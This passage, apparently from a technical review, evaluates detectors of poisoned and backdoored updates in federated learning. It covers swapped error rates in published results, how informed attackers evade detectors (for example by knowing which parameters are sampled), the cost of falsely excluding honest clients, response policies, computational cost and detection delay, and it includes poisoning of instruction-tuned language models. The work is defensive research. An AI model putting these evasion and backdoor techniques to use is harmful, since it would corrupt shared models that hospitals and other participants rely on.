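As noted earlier, the false positive and false negative rates in Dou and colleagues' results appear to be swapped. For FLAME under the Trim attack on CIFAR-10, the printed rates of 0.09 and 0.28 would give an accuracy of 0.85, but swapping them gives the published 0.78. Swapping the rates also fits the results for three further backdoor attacks. Dou and colleagues cite FLTrust's false positive rate of 0.49 under one of those attacks as evidence that it performs poorly. With the rates swapped, FLTrust still performs poorly,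 but the 49% is the share of attackers it missed, and it flagged 22% of honest clients.

As the previous section explained, the accuracy reported for SafeFL's median version can't come from its published rule, so the tables in this section leave that version out.

Dou and colleagues' method also had an advantage in testing because they tried four combinations of clustering algorithms on CIFAR-10 and made the best one the standard version. The other three scored between 70% and 98%, depending on the attack. With 30% of clients malicious, a detector that flagged no clients would score 70%. For a fair comparison, the rival detectors would need the same kind of search on the same data.

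### Errors under attack

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results with the two error rates swapped. The informed attack is untargeted, and the attacker knows every client's model and how the server merges them.

| Detector | Distributed backdoor: honest flagged | Distributed backdoor: attackers missed | Informed attack: honest flagged | Informed attack: attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 23% | 7% | 18% | 34% |
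| FLDetector | 9% | 15% | 13% | 20% |
| FedREDefense | 26% | 23% | 17% | 10% |
| FreqFed | 14% | 4% | 14% | 27% |
| FLTrust | 20% | 21% | 27% | 37% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 0% | 0% | 22% | 45% |
| DeepSight | 17% | 0% | 20% | 29% |
| SafeFL, clustering version | 0% | 0% | 6% | 3% |

BackdoorIndicator, which looks only for backdoors, missed nearly half the attackers in the untargeted attack.

FLAME flagged 43% of clients when all were honest, about 44% under the backdoor attack and 47% under the Trim attack. Because this share is nearly constant, more of the flagged clients happen to be malicious when there are more attackers, so FLAME looks better in tests with many attackers. Its false positive rate fell from 43% without an attack to 23% under the backdoor attack, and its accuracy under the Trim attack rose from 62% with 10% of clients malicious to 81% with 40%.

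A detector that misses more attackers can still limit a backdoor better. Against Neurotoxin, an attack designed to make backdoors last longer, FLAME missed 27% of attackers on CIFAR-10, and the backdoor worked on 35% of triggered images. FreqFed missed 22% of attackers, but the backdoor worked on 60% of triggered images. FLAME also limits the size of updates and adds noise, which may have weakened the malicious updates it missed.

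### Independent evidence

Research groups can get very different results for the same detector, as they did when testing FLDetector against the A Little Is Enough attack on CIFAR-10. In a test with median aggregation by Zhang and colleagues, who developed FLDetector, it missed only two of 28 attackers. Dou and colleagues measured its accuracy at 73%, barely above the 70% that flagging nobody would score. In tests by Gabrielli and colleagues, where the malicious clients changed every round, it did no better than chance. The last two groups were also testing detectors of their own, and the three set-ups differed enough to account for much of the gap.

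In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed how researchers test defences against poisoning and found six common pitfalls. About 30% of the surveyed works used only MNIST, which is naturally hard to poison, and 40% used simplistic attacks. They re-evaluated three representative defences and found that the pitfalls had led to wrong conclusions about robustness.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built FLPoison, a public benchmark that runs 15 attacks and 17 defences under the same conditions, with three training algorithms and several levels of data variation. They note that researchers often test defences against deliberately altered updates separately from defences against poisoned data, although a server may face both kinds of attack. Their review of attacks also shows that simple detection can do worse than robust aggregation. Krum and the median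 work well against random noise and flipped signs, but both attacks still do noticeable harm when the server uses a basic outlier detector such as Auror.

By these standards, Dou and colleagues' comparison is better than most, since it covers five datasets and eleven attack scenarios, including combined attacks that several detectors handled badly. When half the attackers used the Trim attack and half used the Distributed Backdoor Attack, DeepSight missed 45% of all attackers on CIFAR-10 and BackdoorIndicator missed 39%. A group with no stake in SafeFL still needs to confirm its low error rates.

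### More uneven data

Dou and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 tests with only three of the ten classes on each client. Under the Distributed Backdoor Attack, BackdoorIndicator's accuracy fell from 100% to 74%, and the accuracy of both FLDetector and FreqFed fell from 89% to 72%. All three were only slightly more accurate than a detector that never flags anyone.

Other detectors' scores changed less. FLAME, FLTrust and SafeFL's clustering version each dropped one percentage point and DeepSight dropped three, while FedREDefense rose from 75% to 84%. FLDetector did worse on the more uneven data under five of the six attacks. SafeFL's lowest score was 92%, against the informed attack.

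For this test, Dou and colleagues report only accuracy, which doesn't show whether missed attackers or false alarms increased. With 30% of clients malicious, an accuracy of 72% could mean that a detector caught almost no attackers, or that it caught them all and flagged 40% of honest clients. An operator would need to know which, because only in the second case would clients with unusual data be losing their influence on the model.

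They also varied the unevenness of the data on a scale from 0.1 to 0.9. The results are hard to interpret because 0.1 means IID data under the paper's formula when there are ten classes, but the discussion describes 0.1 as extreme variation. FLDetector's accuracy under the Trim attack rises from 89% at 0.1 to 100% at 0.9. If the formula is right, FLDetector improved as the data became more uneven, which contradicts what Dou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues say about it.

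*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) also reports that methods based on the updates alone flag legitimate updates as malicious on non-IID data, which lowers the model's accuracy. The paper promotes remote attestation instead, in which clients must prove that their devices ran the proper training software, so its authors have a reason to stress the weaknesses of anomaly detection. Their finding still agrees with the tests above.

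*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, gives advice based on this pattern. For backdoors on IID data, it recommends checks on consistency over time, such as FLDetector. On non-IID data, it recommends filtering more conservatively and combining the filter with other defences. When the data vary strongly, it suggests the server may need a trusted reference, such as its own test data.

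Irregular participation can also cause errors, because gaps in a client's history make its next update harder to predict. When the server picked 80% of clients at random each round instead of using all of them, FLDetector's accuracy under the Trim attack fell from 96% to 75%.

### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows what a detector measures can lower the chance of being caught by sending updates that deviate less, though these also have a smaller effect. Small deviations are harder to detect because they resemble the ordinary variation among honest clients. In the invented example, a malicious client whose average score is 1 instead of 3 stays below the cut-off of 2.0 in 84% of rounds. The server could lower the cut-off to 1.0 and catch such a client half the time, but it would then flag 16% of honest clients.

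The Trim attack and the informed attack are both untargeted, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the attacker's knowledge matters. On CIFAR-10, detection accuracy was lower under the informed attack, falling from 85% to 70% for FLTrust, from 96% to 85% for FLDetector, from 88% to 77% for DeepSight, and from 100% to 95% for SafeFL's clustering version. FLAME missed 34% of attackers instead of 9%, but its accuracy fell only from 78% to 77% because it also raised fewer false alarms.

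The informed attack also reduced the accuracy of the final models. SafeFL's model reached 80%, compared with 65% for FLDetector, 62% for FLTrust and 59% for FLAME. Taking the median of the updates without flagging any clients gave only 21%. Even a detector that makes many errors can therefore protect the model better than some robust aggregation rules.

Researchers who attack their own detectors tend to find them more robust than others do. Cao and colleagues' attack on their detector, FLTrust, did little damage. But in Dou and colleagues' test, FLTrust missed 37% of informed attackers, and its model was 19 percentage points less accurate than without an attack. Zhang and colleagues judged their detector, FLDetector, effective against informed attackers, but it missed 20% of them in Dou and colleagues' test. SafeFL's good result against the informed attack comes from its own designers, so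 it may not hold up when others attack SafeFL.

*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tested defences against attackers who knew everything about the system, using non-IID data and 20 clients. The attackers defeated each single defence with between one and four malicious clients. The paper's three proposed combinations of defences all held, even against eight malicious clients, probably because an update must pass several different checks at once. However, these results also come from the defences' designers.

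A server can also limit what attackers learn by keeping its decisions secret. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) designed a system, described in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, that publishes proof of correct filtering without revealing which clients it rejected, or how many. They argue that this denies attackers the feedback they would need to find the cut-off. But an honest hospital couldn't learn from the public record that the server had excluded it, so it would have no reason to appeal. The server could tell the hospital privately, but notifying every client it flags would also give feedback to the attackers among them.

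### What a false flag costs

When the server excludes an honest client, that client has no influence on the model for that round. If the server often excludes the same client, the model learns little from its data and may work badly for the people that client serves. If the clients are hospitals, those people are patients, who had no part in the decision and may never hear about it.

A false flag can also cost a client money. *Fairness in Federated Learning*, which reviews 121 papers, describes schemes that reward clients in proportion to their contributions. These schemes are most relevant to organisations that compete in the same market. If a scheme pays only for merged updates and the server wrongly rejects a company's updates in a fifth of rounds, the company loses a fifth of its payment. Telling the other members why the updates were rejected would also damage the company's reputation.

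These harms are unlikely to affect all clients equally. According to the review, clients that serve minority populations or work with poor infrastructure often have less data and computing power, and may be left out of training repeatedly, even before a detector mistakes any of them for attackers. One of the review's main criticisms is that researchers confuse protecting the system with protecting its users. A filter that keeps out every attacker can still fail to protect users if it also keeps out the only clinic that treats a certain group.

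Overall accuracy may not reveal the harm from excluding an honest client. Suppose one of ten hospitals holds nearly all the examples of a rare disease, which makes up 2% of the test cases. If the server always excludes that hospital, the model may miss every case of the disease, but its overall accuracy falls by at most two percentage points. The robust rules that Karimireddy and colleagues tested similarly reduced accuracy on the rarer digits. An operator can check for this by measuring accuracy for each class or group, provided the test data include enough rare cases.

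Dou and colleagues checked whether SafeFL makes a model less fair. CIFAR-10 has no information about people, so they used odd- and even-numbered classes as a stand-in for a trait such as sex. Without an attack, SafeFL scored about the same as plain averaging on two standard fairness measures. But holding odd-numbered classes doesn't make a client rare or poorly equipped, so the test can't show how SafeFL would treat a client with unusual data. The fairness review finds this problem throughout the field, with fewer than 10% of the papers it covers testing their methods on data from their intended setting.

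### What to do with a flagged client

The harm from a false flag also depends on how the server responds. In the next invented example, a detector flags an attacker in 85% of rounds and an honest client in 5%, independently in each round. Both clients take part in 100 rounds, and the attacker attacks in every round.

| Response to a flag | Attacker's updates merged | Honest client's updates merged |
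|---|---|---|
| Exclude the update for that round | 15 | 95 |
| Halve the update's weight for that round | 15 in full, 85 at half weight | 95 in full, 5 at half weight |
| Remove the client permanently at the first flag | 0.2 on average | 19 on average |
| Exclude each flagged update, and remove the client after three flags in a row | 0.6 on average | 94 on average |

Excluding a flagged client for one round does little harm to an honest client that is rarely flagged. Dou et al. and Gabrielli et al. both chose this approach. However, a persistent attacker can try again every round. Here, 15 poisoned updates enter the model, which may be enough to maintain a backdoor.

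**A lower weight** is gentler still and suits borderline cases. Lesaignoux and colleagues' full system can give less weight to updates that are less similar to the others, which reduces the harm from flagging an honest client or missing a malicious one. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* relies on lower weights alone. But a lower weight doesn't stop an attacker who can send an update of any length, so the server also has to limit the length of updates. In the earlier example where one client in ten sent −5.0, halving that client's weight still gives an average of about −0.17, which moves the model the wrong way.

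**Permanent removal** stops a persistent attacker soonest and prevents it from regaining access by behaving normally for a while. When Zhang and colleagues had malicious clients attack for 50 rounds and then behave normally for 50, the clients' anomaly scores fell to about the level of honest clients' during the normal periods. A server using only current scores would have accepted their updates again. FLDetector also restarts training after a removal, which discards any damage the attackers have already done. But one false alarm excludes an honest client for good. In the example, the average honest client contributes only 19 updates before it is removed.

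Waiting for three flags in a row seems to combine the advantages of exclusion and removal because the example assumes that false alarms are random. A hospital with unusual patients might receive a false flag in 80% of rounds and would then get three in a row after about five rounds on average, almost as soon as the attacker. An attacker who poisoned only every third update would rarely get three in a row. Repeated flags show that a client is consistently unusual, but the server needs other evidence to tell whether it is malicious.

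An operator can also set a higher cut-off for investigating a client than for leaving out its update. With the scores from the first example, the server could leave out updates that score above 1.5 and investigate only clients whose updates score above 3.0. This would exclude 93% of malicious updates and 7% of honest ones. If one client in 100 were malicious, 79% of investigations would be of real attackers, compared with 12% if the server investigated every client whose update it left out.

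## How much time does checking add to each round?

A server that only averages can add each update to a running total as it arrives and then delete it. A server that checks updates may have to wait until enough have arrived to compare, keep them all in memory, compute their scores and run test data through the clients' models. (Cryptographic checks take further time, which a later section covers.)

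The examples below mostly use a model with 11 million parameters, roughly the size of ResNet-18, a common image classifier. At four bytes per parameter, an update is 44 megabytes, so a cohort of 100 clients sends 4.4 gigabytes.

### Waiting for updates and storing them

Krum, FLAME and other detectors that compare clients within a round can't finish scoring until the last update they use arrives. Suppose the 80th of 100 updates arrives after 160 seconds and the 95th after 240. If a server normally merges the first 80 but waits for 95 to make its comparison more reliable, the round takes 80 seconds longer. This added wait is many times longer than the server-side checks timed later in this section.

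The server can do much of the computing while it waits for client updates. FLDetector's forecasts depend only on earlier rounds, so the server can compute them before any update arrives. FLTrust's server can train its reference update while the clients are training. Even Krum can compare each new update with those already received, so when the last of 100 updates arrives, only 99 of the 4,950 comparisons and the ranking remain.

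Storage is harder to avoid. Averaging needs 44 megabytes for the running total, however many clients take part, but comparing 100 updates with one another requires storing all 4.4 gigabytes. FLDetector also keeps each client's previous update, which doubles the amount. With 10,000 clients, the current updates alone take 440 gigabytes. If they don't fit in memory, reading them from a disk at two gigabytes per second takes 220 seconds per pass.

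### Which computations grow fastest

Comparing every pair of n updates takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. That is 45 for ten hospitals, 4,950 for 100 clients and 49,995,000 for 10,000 clients, so 100 times as many clients means about 10,000 times as many comparisons. Here n is the number of clients picked for the round, so a server that picks 100 phones per round makes 4,950 comparisons whether it picks them from a thousand phones or a million.

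Krum compares full updates in pairs, so its work grows with the square of the number of clients and in proportion to the model's size. FLDetector compares each update only with the forecast for that client, so doubling the number of clients doubles that part of the work. It also estimates the curvature once per round, which takes longer for larger models but doesn't depend on the number of clients.

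Other detectors save time by looking only at the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each class. Liu and Papadimitratos (2026), in *FedTrident*, describe one for vehicles that jointly train a model to recognise road conditions. It targets clients that relabel one class as another, for example "water" as "dry". In each round, the server does the following:

1. For each class, it adds up how far the clients moved that class's output parameters and measures how much they disagree about the direction.
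2. It picks the two classes with the highest combined scores as the likely source and target of the attack.
3. It splits the clients into two groups by their changes to those two classes' parameters, and rejects the denser group.

The output layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies six road conditions has 6 × (512 + 1) = 3,078 parameters, or about 0.03% of the model.

The next table estimates the main work for each method in steps. In each step, the server adds or compares one pair of numbers. The table includes FoolsGold, an older method that compares the clients' output layers in pairs and gives less weight to clients that are too alike.

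| Method | What the server processes | Steps, 100 clients | Steps, 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Each full update | 1.1 billion | 110 billion |
| Krum | Every pair of full updates | 54 billion | 550 trillion |
| FLDetector | Each full update and its forecast | 1.1 billion, plus the curvature estimate | 110 billion, plus the curvature estimate |
| FoolsGold | Every pair of output layers | 15 million | 154 billion |
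| FedTrident | Each output layer | 0.3 million | 31 million |

A graphics processor that performs ten trillion steps per second would need at least 0.005 seconds to run Krum with 100 clients and 55 seconds with 10,000. The quadratic growth in Krum's running time therefore hardly matters in a small consortium, where moving the data may take longer than the arithmetic. With a large cohort, even FoolsGold's short comparisons require more steps than averaging the full updates.

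FedTrident's figure covers only detection. The server also keeps a running total of each client's accepted updates, so it can subtract them if it later excludes the client. Liu and Papadimitratos count this as one operation per client, but each total has as many numbers as the model has parameters. Updating the totals for 100 clients takes another 1.1 billion steps, as many as averaging does.

Their count for the median can't be right either. They give a number of steps proportional to M · log(M · d), where M is the number of clients and d is the number of parameters. For 100 clients and 11 million parameters, that comes to about 3,000 steps, but the server has to read 1.1 billion numbers just to find the medians. Their broader point still holds, since FedTrident's detection step needs far less computation than Krum.

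### Running test data

When a server tests clients' models on data, the time depends on how many models it tests, how many examples it uses and how long each example takes. Model size is a poor guide to the time per example. On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, Liu and Papadimitratos measured 2.18 milliseconds for a pass through ResNet-18 and 13.24 milliseconds for DenseNet-121, even though DenseNet-121's parameters take up about 40% less memory.

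If each pass handles one image, testing a merged ResNet-18 model on 100 images takes about 0.2 seconds. Testing each of 100 clients' models the same way takes 22 seconds. DeepSight, in the version described earlier, runs 60,000 random inputs through every client's model, which would take 3.6 hours for 100 clients. Graphics processors can handle many inputs at once, so the actual times would be much shorter, but the ratios between the methods would stay roughly the same.

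FedTrident has an optional test of this kind. After merging, the server measures how well the new model recognises the suspected source class and discards the model if the result is much worse than in the previous round. The test set for one of the road tasks has 14,550 images, and processing them one at a time would take 32 seconds. Liu and Papadimitratos recommend the test only for systems that have enough computing power to spare.

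### CRAFT: using compression as a detector

Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth. In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Shome and Eiers (2026) use this compression to detect attacks. Their method, CRAFT, uses a compressor called SZ2, which predicts each number and rounds the difference between the prediction and the actual value within a set error limit. How well an update compresses depends on how regular its numbers are, and an attack may disturb that regularity even when the update's length and direction look normal.

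The server can't trust measurements that a client reports about its own compression, so it makes them itself:

1. It decompresses every update. For each parameter, it then subtracts the cohort's median and divides by a median-based measure of spread.
2. It compresses and decompresses the result, and records five numbers for each client: two measures of the error, the cosine similarity before and after, the change in the share of near-zero values, and how much smaller the file became.
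3. It puts the five numbers on a common scale and treats each client as a point in five dimensions. It then finds the client around which the smallest ball contains more than half the cohort.
4. It gives each client a weight that falls with its distance from that centre.
5. It takes a weighted median of the decompressed updates for each parameter.

If d is a client's distance divided by the radius of the ball, its weight in the tests was:

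weight = 1 / (1 + (2d)⁴)

A client a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge gets a weight of 0.94. The weight is 0.50 halfway out and 0.06 at the edge.

With 25 clients, the ball contains 13, so this formula gives each of the other 12 a weight of at most 0.06 even if all are honest. Shome and Eiers found that accuracy without an attack stayed close to that of plain averaging, but the clients in that test had IID data. With non-IID data, the same clients might fall outside the ball every round.

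In the main tests, 9 of 25 clients were malicious and the data were IID. CRAFT produced the most accurate model in 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best method in the others. All the attacks were untargeted, so the tests didn't measure how well CRAFT stops backdoors. In a separate test, as the data became less uniform, the attackers' combined weight under one attack rose from 0.28% to 1.21%, still far below their 36% share of the clients.

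On CIFAR-10, the server's part of the round took about 1.35 seconds with CRAFT, compared with 0.40 seconds for decompressing and averaging the updates. With CRAFT, it took 3.11 seconds on Fashion-MNIST and 3.30 seconds on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, both of which used larger models. Shome and Eiers don't name the hardware.

Nearly all the extra time went into compressing the updates again and measuring the results. The search for the centre compares every pair of clients, but it took less than 0.3 milliseconds because each client is represented by only five numbers at that stage.

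The extra 0.95 seconds on CIFAR-10 comes to about 0.04 seconds per client. As a rough forecast, recompression would take about 190 seconds with 5,000 clients, while the pairwise search would take at most 12. The search would not become the slower part until there were about 80,000 clients. The server can divide the recompression among several machines because it recompresses each client's update separately.

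### Other measured costs

Subramanian and colleagues timed FedMAST over full training runs of 200 rounds, with ten clients per round and a model of about 270,000 parameters. FedMAST increased the average run time from 98.5 to 107.4 minutes, which is 9.1%, or about 2.7 seconds per round.

An update to this model is only about a megabyte, so reading ten of them can't account for much of the 2.7 seconds. Computing the features probably takes longer. Several of them, including the spectral drift described earlier, require the singular values of a layer's weights. Doubling a square layer's width quadruples its parameters, but finding the singular values then takes about eight times as long.

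If FedMAST's checking time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, checking ten updates to the 11-million-parameter model would take about 110 seconds. Training would also take longer, so the percentage that checking adds to each round might change much less than the number of seconds.

*ProtegoFed* takes a different approach, in which clients clean their training data once before the first round. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, designed it for organisations that jointly adapt a language model to follow instructions. The organisations are honest, but some of their users may have supplied poisoned examples. Cleaning takes three stages:

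1. Each client computes how every training example would change one small part of the model, then groups examples with similar effects. It sends the centre of its largest group to the server.
2. The server groups the clients' centres in the same way, finds the centre of the largest group and sends that back.
3. Each client groups its examples again with the server's centre included, and keeps only the examples in the same group as that centre.

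With 25 clients, the three stages took 12.43, 0.07 and 0.39 seconds. Together that is about 1% of the training time for 100 rounds, or about as long as one round. The whole run was still shorter than one without cleaning, because removing the poisoned examples, about 10% of the data in this test, left less data to train on. An organisation with clean data would spend time on cleaning without getting that saving.

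ProtegoFed doesn't check updates, and a malicious client could skip the cleaning. To guard against such clients, Zhao and colleagues combined ProtegoFed with FreqFed, whose checks would add time to every round.

| Method | Test | What the researchers timed | Time without it | Time with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedMAST | CIFAR-10, 10 clients per round | The whole run, divided by 200 rounds | 29.6 s | 32.2 s |
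| CRAFT | CIFAR-10, 25 clients per round | The server's step in each round | 0.40 s | 1.35 s |
| ProtegoFed | Language model, 25 clients | Cleaning before the first round | None | 12.9 s, once |

These figures can't show which method is fastest. CRAFT more than triples the server's time, while FedMAST adds only 9.1%, but the FedMAST figure includes the clients' training and the CRAFT figure doesn't. In a round of 29.6 seconds, CRAFT's extra 0.95 seconds would add about 3%. A fair comparison would require running both on the same machine with the same model and cohort.

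### Checking only part of the model

A server can save the most time by checking only a small part of the model. CustodianFL's first check compares a single layer, and FedTrident uses only the output layer.

Zhao and colleagues tested how much the choice of layer matters. They trained the language model with LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small additions called adapters. Each adapter consists of two narrow matrices, A and B, whose product is added to one of the frozen weight matrices. The table shows how well ProtegoFed found poisoned examples when it checked different parts of the model.

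| Part examined | Parameters | Poisoned examples found | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix B, last layer | 16,384 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Matrix B, middle layer | 16,384 | 82% | 0.58 |
| Matrix B, first layer | 16,384 | 28% | 0.15 |
| Matrix A, last layer | 16,384 | 37% | 0.14 |
| Output layer | 131 million | 76% | 0.59 |
| Input layer | 131 million | 54% | 0.27 |

The best matrix to check had 8,000 times fewer parameters than the output layer and gave better results. Zhao and colleagues explain that each client has too few examples to form clear groups when each is described by so many numbers. But with two of the other three matrices of the same size, the check missed most of the poisoned examples, so a server has to know which matrix to use.

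An attacker who knows which layer the server checks can put the harmful changes in other layers. BC-Layers, one of the attacks used to test FedMAST, already concentrates its changes in the layers that matter most for the backdoor.

### Avoiding pairwise comparisons

Some scores appear to require comparing every pair of updates but don't. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, present a detector called FedDAB that scores each client by its average cosine similarity with all the others. As written, the formula compares all pairs. The server can get the same result by scaling every update to length 1 and adding them all up:

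average similarity of client k = (ûₖ · S − 1) / (n − 1)

Here ûₖ is client k's scaled update and S is the sum of all n scaled updates. The product ûₖ · S is the sum of client k's similarities to all n clients. This includes its similarity of 1 to itself, so the formula subtracts 1. With 100 clients, the server makes 100 comparisons with S instead of 4,950 between pairs of clients.

Krum can't use this shortcut, because it depends on finding the nearest neighbours of each client's update. The simpler rule that adds up distances to all the other updates could use a similar shortcut, but Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding clients can defeat that rule. Krum's protection against such attacks therefore requires more computation.

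FedDAB's second score avoids pairwise comparisons. The server takes the 30% of parameters that a client changed most and checks whether the signs of those changes match the most common signs in the cohort. To smooth out variation between rounds, it combines the current signs with those from the last three rounds. A sign can be positive, negative or zero, so it fits in two bits. For the 11-million-parameter model, three rounds of signs take up about 8 megabytes per client, compared with 44 megabytes for one full update.

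FedDAB rejects a client if either of its two scores is at least one standard deviation from the median. If honest scores followed a normal distribution, each check would reject about 32% of honest clients in a clean round. Computing the scores faster therefore does not reduce false alarms.

Some of the time FedDAB adds to each round is spent on the clients. During training, each client also runs its examples through the shared model and its own previous model, and adjusts its training to keep honest updates more alike. A training step usually takes about three times as long as a single pass through a model, so the two extra passes could make training take about two-thirds longer. Those two models don't change during the round, so a client can save time by storing their outputs and reusing them.

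### Random projections and sampling

A random projection shortens updates while roughly preserving the distances between them. In one fast version, the server randomly assigns each parameter to one of 1,000 buckets and gives it a random plus or minus sign, using the same buckets and signs for every client. For each update, it then adds up the signed values in each bucket.

The server then compares the lists of 1,000 totals instead of the full updates. The typical error in a squared distance is at most √(2/1,000), or about 4.5%. For 100 clients, filling the buckets takes 1.1 billion steps and comparing all the pairs takes 5 million, while Krum on full updates takes 54 billion.

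Whether projection saves time depends on its type. In a slower version, every parameter contributes to all 1,000 totals. This takes 1.1 trillion steps for 100 clients, about 20 times as many as the comparisons it replaces, and would save time only with more than about 2,000 clients.

Sampling is faster still. FLANDERS checks only 500 randomly chosen parameters, which works well when an attack changes most of the model. But if an attacker changes only one parameter in 1,000, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of missing every changed parameter. A projection includes every parameter, but a small, targeted change may still affect the total distance too little to stand out.

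Both methods depend on keeping the random choices secret. An attacker who knows which parameters are sampled can submit normal values for them, as Gabrielli and colleagues showed for FLANDERS, and an attacker who knows the buckets can choose changes that cancel out within each one. The server can prevent both attacks by making the random choices after the updates arrive, but only if the detector doesn't need the same choices in later rounds.

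### Running a cheap check first

CustodianFL runs its stricter test only when a quick comparison looks suspicious. If the quick check takes c₁ seconds, the full check takes c₂ seconds and the server needs the full check in a share q of rounds, then:

average added time = c₁ + q · c₂

If every round gets a 0.2-second quick check and the 10% of rounds that raise an alarm also get a 10-second full check, checking adds an average of 1.2 seconds per round. But an attacker can set off the alarm in every round by sending an obviously strange update, which raises the average to 10.2 seconds. If rounds have a fixed deadline, the operator has to plan for that case unless the full check can run after the round ends.

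The quick check also has to catch everything the full check is meant to find, because a two-stage system misses any attack that passes the first stage.

### From the test bench to real networks

Researchers usually simulate all the clients on one or a few machines. Liu and Papadimitratos, for example, simulated 100 vehicles on a server with a single A100. They also ran the models on a small computer suitable for vehicles, where a pass through ResNet-18 took 9.93 milliseconds, more than four times as long as on the A100. A check that is quick on a server may therefore be slow if clients have to run it.

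The percentage depends on how long the rest of the round takes. FedMAST's 2.7 seconds would be about 1.7% of the 162-second phone round in the first section's example. If hospitals trained for an hour between updates, it would be less than 0.1%. Over 10,000 rounds, though, 2.7 seconds per round adds up to 7.5 hours.

On a slow network, the server's computing time makes up a smaller share of each round, because clients take longer to send their updates. A 44-megabyte update takes 35 seconds to upload at ten megabits per second. But checks that send extra data also take longer. At the same speed, a BaFFLe validator needs 160 seconds to download a 200-megabyte model history, or 16 seconds if the history is compressed to 20 megabytes.

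### Large language models and adapters

A full update to a language model with seven billion parameters is 28 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. With 25 clients, the server would have to store 700 gigabytes, and Krum would need about 2 trillion steps to compare all 300 pairs of updates.

Adapters greatly reduce this. For example, a model with 32 layers might have adapters on two weight matrices in each layer, with each adapter made up of two matrices of 16,384 parameters each. An update would then have about 2.1 million parameters and take up 8 megabytes. That is smaller than a full update to ResNet-18, although the language model is more than 600 times larger. Comparing all 300 pairs would take about 630 million steps.

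A detector that compares adapter matrices directly could flag a client whose update has exactly the same effect as everyone else's. The model uses only the product of B and A, and different pairs of matrices can have the same product. If B and A were single numbers, for example, B = 2 and A = 3 would have the same effect as B = 1 and A = 6.

The server can compare the products instead, and doesn't have to write them out in full. To find the cosine similarity between B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, it needs the sum of the products of their matching entries, which is:

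trace((B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ))

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In this example, each pair of inner brackets gives a 4×4 matrix. The calculation takes about 130,000 multiplications, while computing one of the full products takes 67 million.

Adapters do much less to speed up detectors that run test data. The server can load the frozen weights once and swap the clients' adapters in and out, but every test input still has to pass through all seven billion parameters for each client.

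## How many rounds pass before a bad client is caught, and what happens meanwhile?

A server can leave a bad update out of the model if it flags the update on arrival. If it flags the client later, the model already includes everything the client sent in the meantime. The delay depends on how long the warm-up lasts, how many submissions the detector needs from a client and how often the client takes part.

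### Measured delays

By default, FLDetector starts checking clients in round 50. In Zhang and colleagues' main tests, malicious clients attacked from the first round, so each had sent 49 bad updates before the first check. In another test, on MNIST, 28 of 100 clients began attacking in round 50, and FLDetector flagged malicious clients at about round 60.

This delay of about ten rounds matches the ten-round window over which FLDetector averages its scores. In the first round of an attack, nine of the ten scores in a client's average come from rounds before the attack, so the average rises gradually. A shorter window would react sooner, but too short a window slightly reduced detection accuracy because the scores fluctuated more. Accuracy also fell slightly when FLDetector started checking before round 50, though it still removed most of the malicious clients.

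When FedMAST starts without stored history, its warm-up lasts two rounds. Subramanian and colleagues tested this with one malicious update per round from round 1. The server accepted the first two malicious updates and rejected the next 98. In those two rounds, the model gave the attacker's answer on 19.9% and 20.5% of triggered images. The backdoor may not account for all of this, because the model had barely begun training and random guessing among ten classes would give the attacker's answer 10% of the time.

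Attacks that only the spectral drift check can detect take longer to catch, because that check needs a client to appear five times. With ten of 100 clients in each round, a client appears once every ten rounds on average, so about 40 rounds pass between its first appearance and its fifth.

A long honest record can delay this check further, because each new score makes up only 30% of the client's moving average. Suppose an honest client with an average of 0 turns malicious and scores +0.6 on every submission. Its average passes the 0.5 minimum only at the sixth bad submission, about 50 rounds after the first. If it scored +1.0 each time, its average would pass the minimum at the second bad submission, about ten rounds after the first.

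Gabrielli and colleagues argue that a defence should ideally exclude a client as soon as it sends its first malicious model. Detectors that check each update on arrival do this when an attack is obvious, but a weaker attack may stand out only after several submissions.

### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose an honest client's anomaly scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the mean rises to 1 when the client turns malicious. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 submissions, the cut-off for a single score has to be about 3.7. The malicious client exceeds that cut-off only about once in 300 submissions.

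The cumulative-sum test, a standard method from industrial quality control, catches such a client much sooner by adding up its scores:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + δ · (xₜ − δ/2))

Here xₜ is the client's latest score and δ is the shift the operator wants to detect, in standard deviations. With δ = 1, the server subtracts 0.5 from each score and adds the result to the sum S, resetting S to zero if it falls below zero. The server raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h.

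| Submission | Client's behaviour | Score | Score − 0.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | Honest | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Honest | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | Malicious | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | Malicious | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | Malicious | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 7 | Malicious | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

While the client is honest, the sum tends to fall by 0.5 per submission, but the reset keeps it near zero. After the client turns malicious, the sum rises by about 0.5 per submission. Without the reset, 100 honest submissions would bring the sum down to about −50, and the client could then send about 100 bad updates before the sum returned to zero.

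With a threshold of h, at least eʰ submissions pass between false alarms on average. To allow one false alarm per A submissions, the operator can therefore set h to the natural logarithm of A. After the shift, the sum rises by δ²/2 per submission, so:

delay ≈ 2 · ln(A) / δ²

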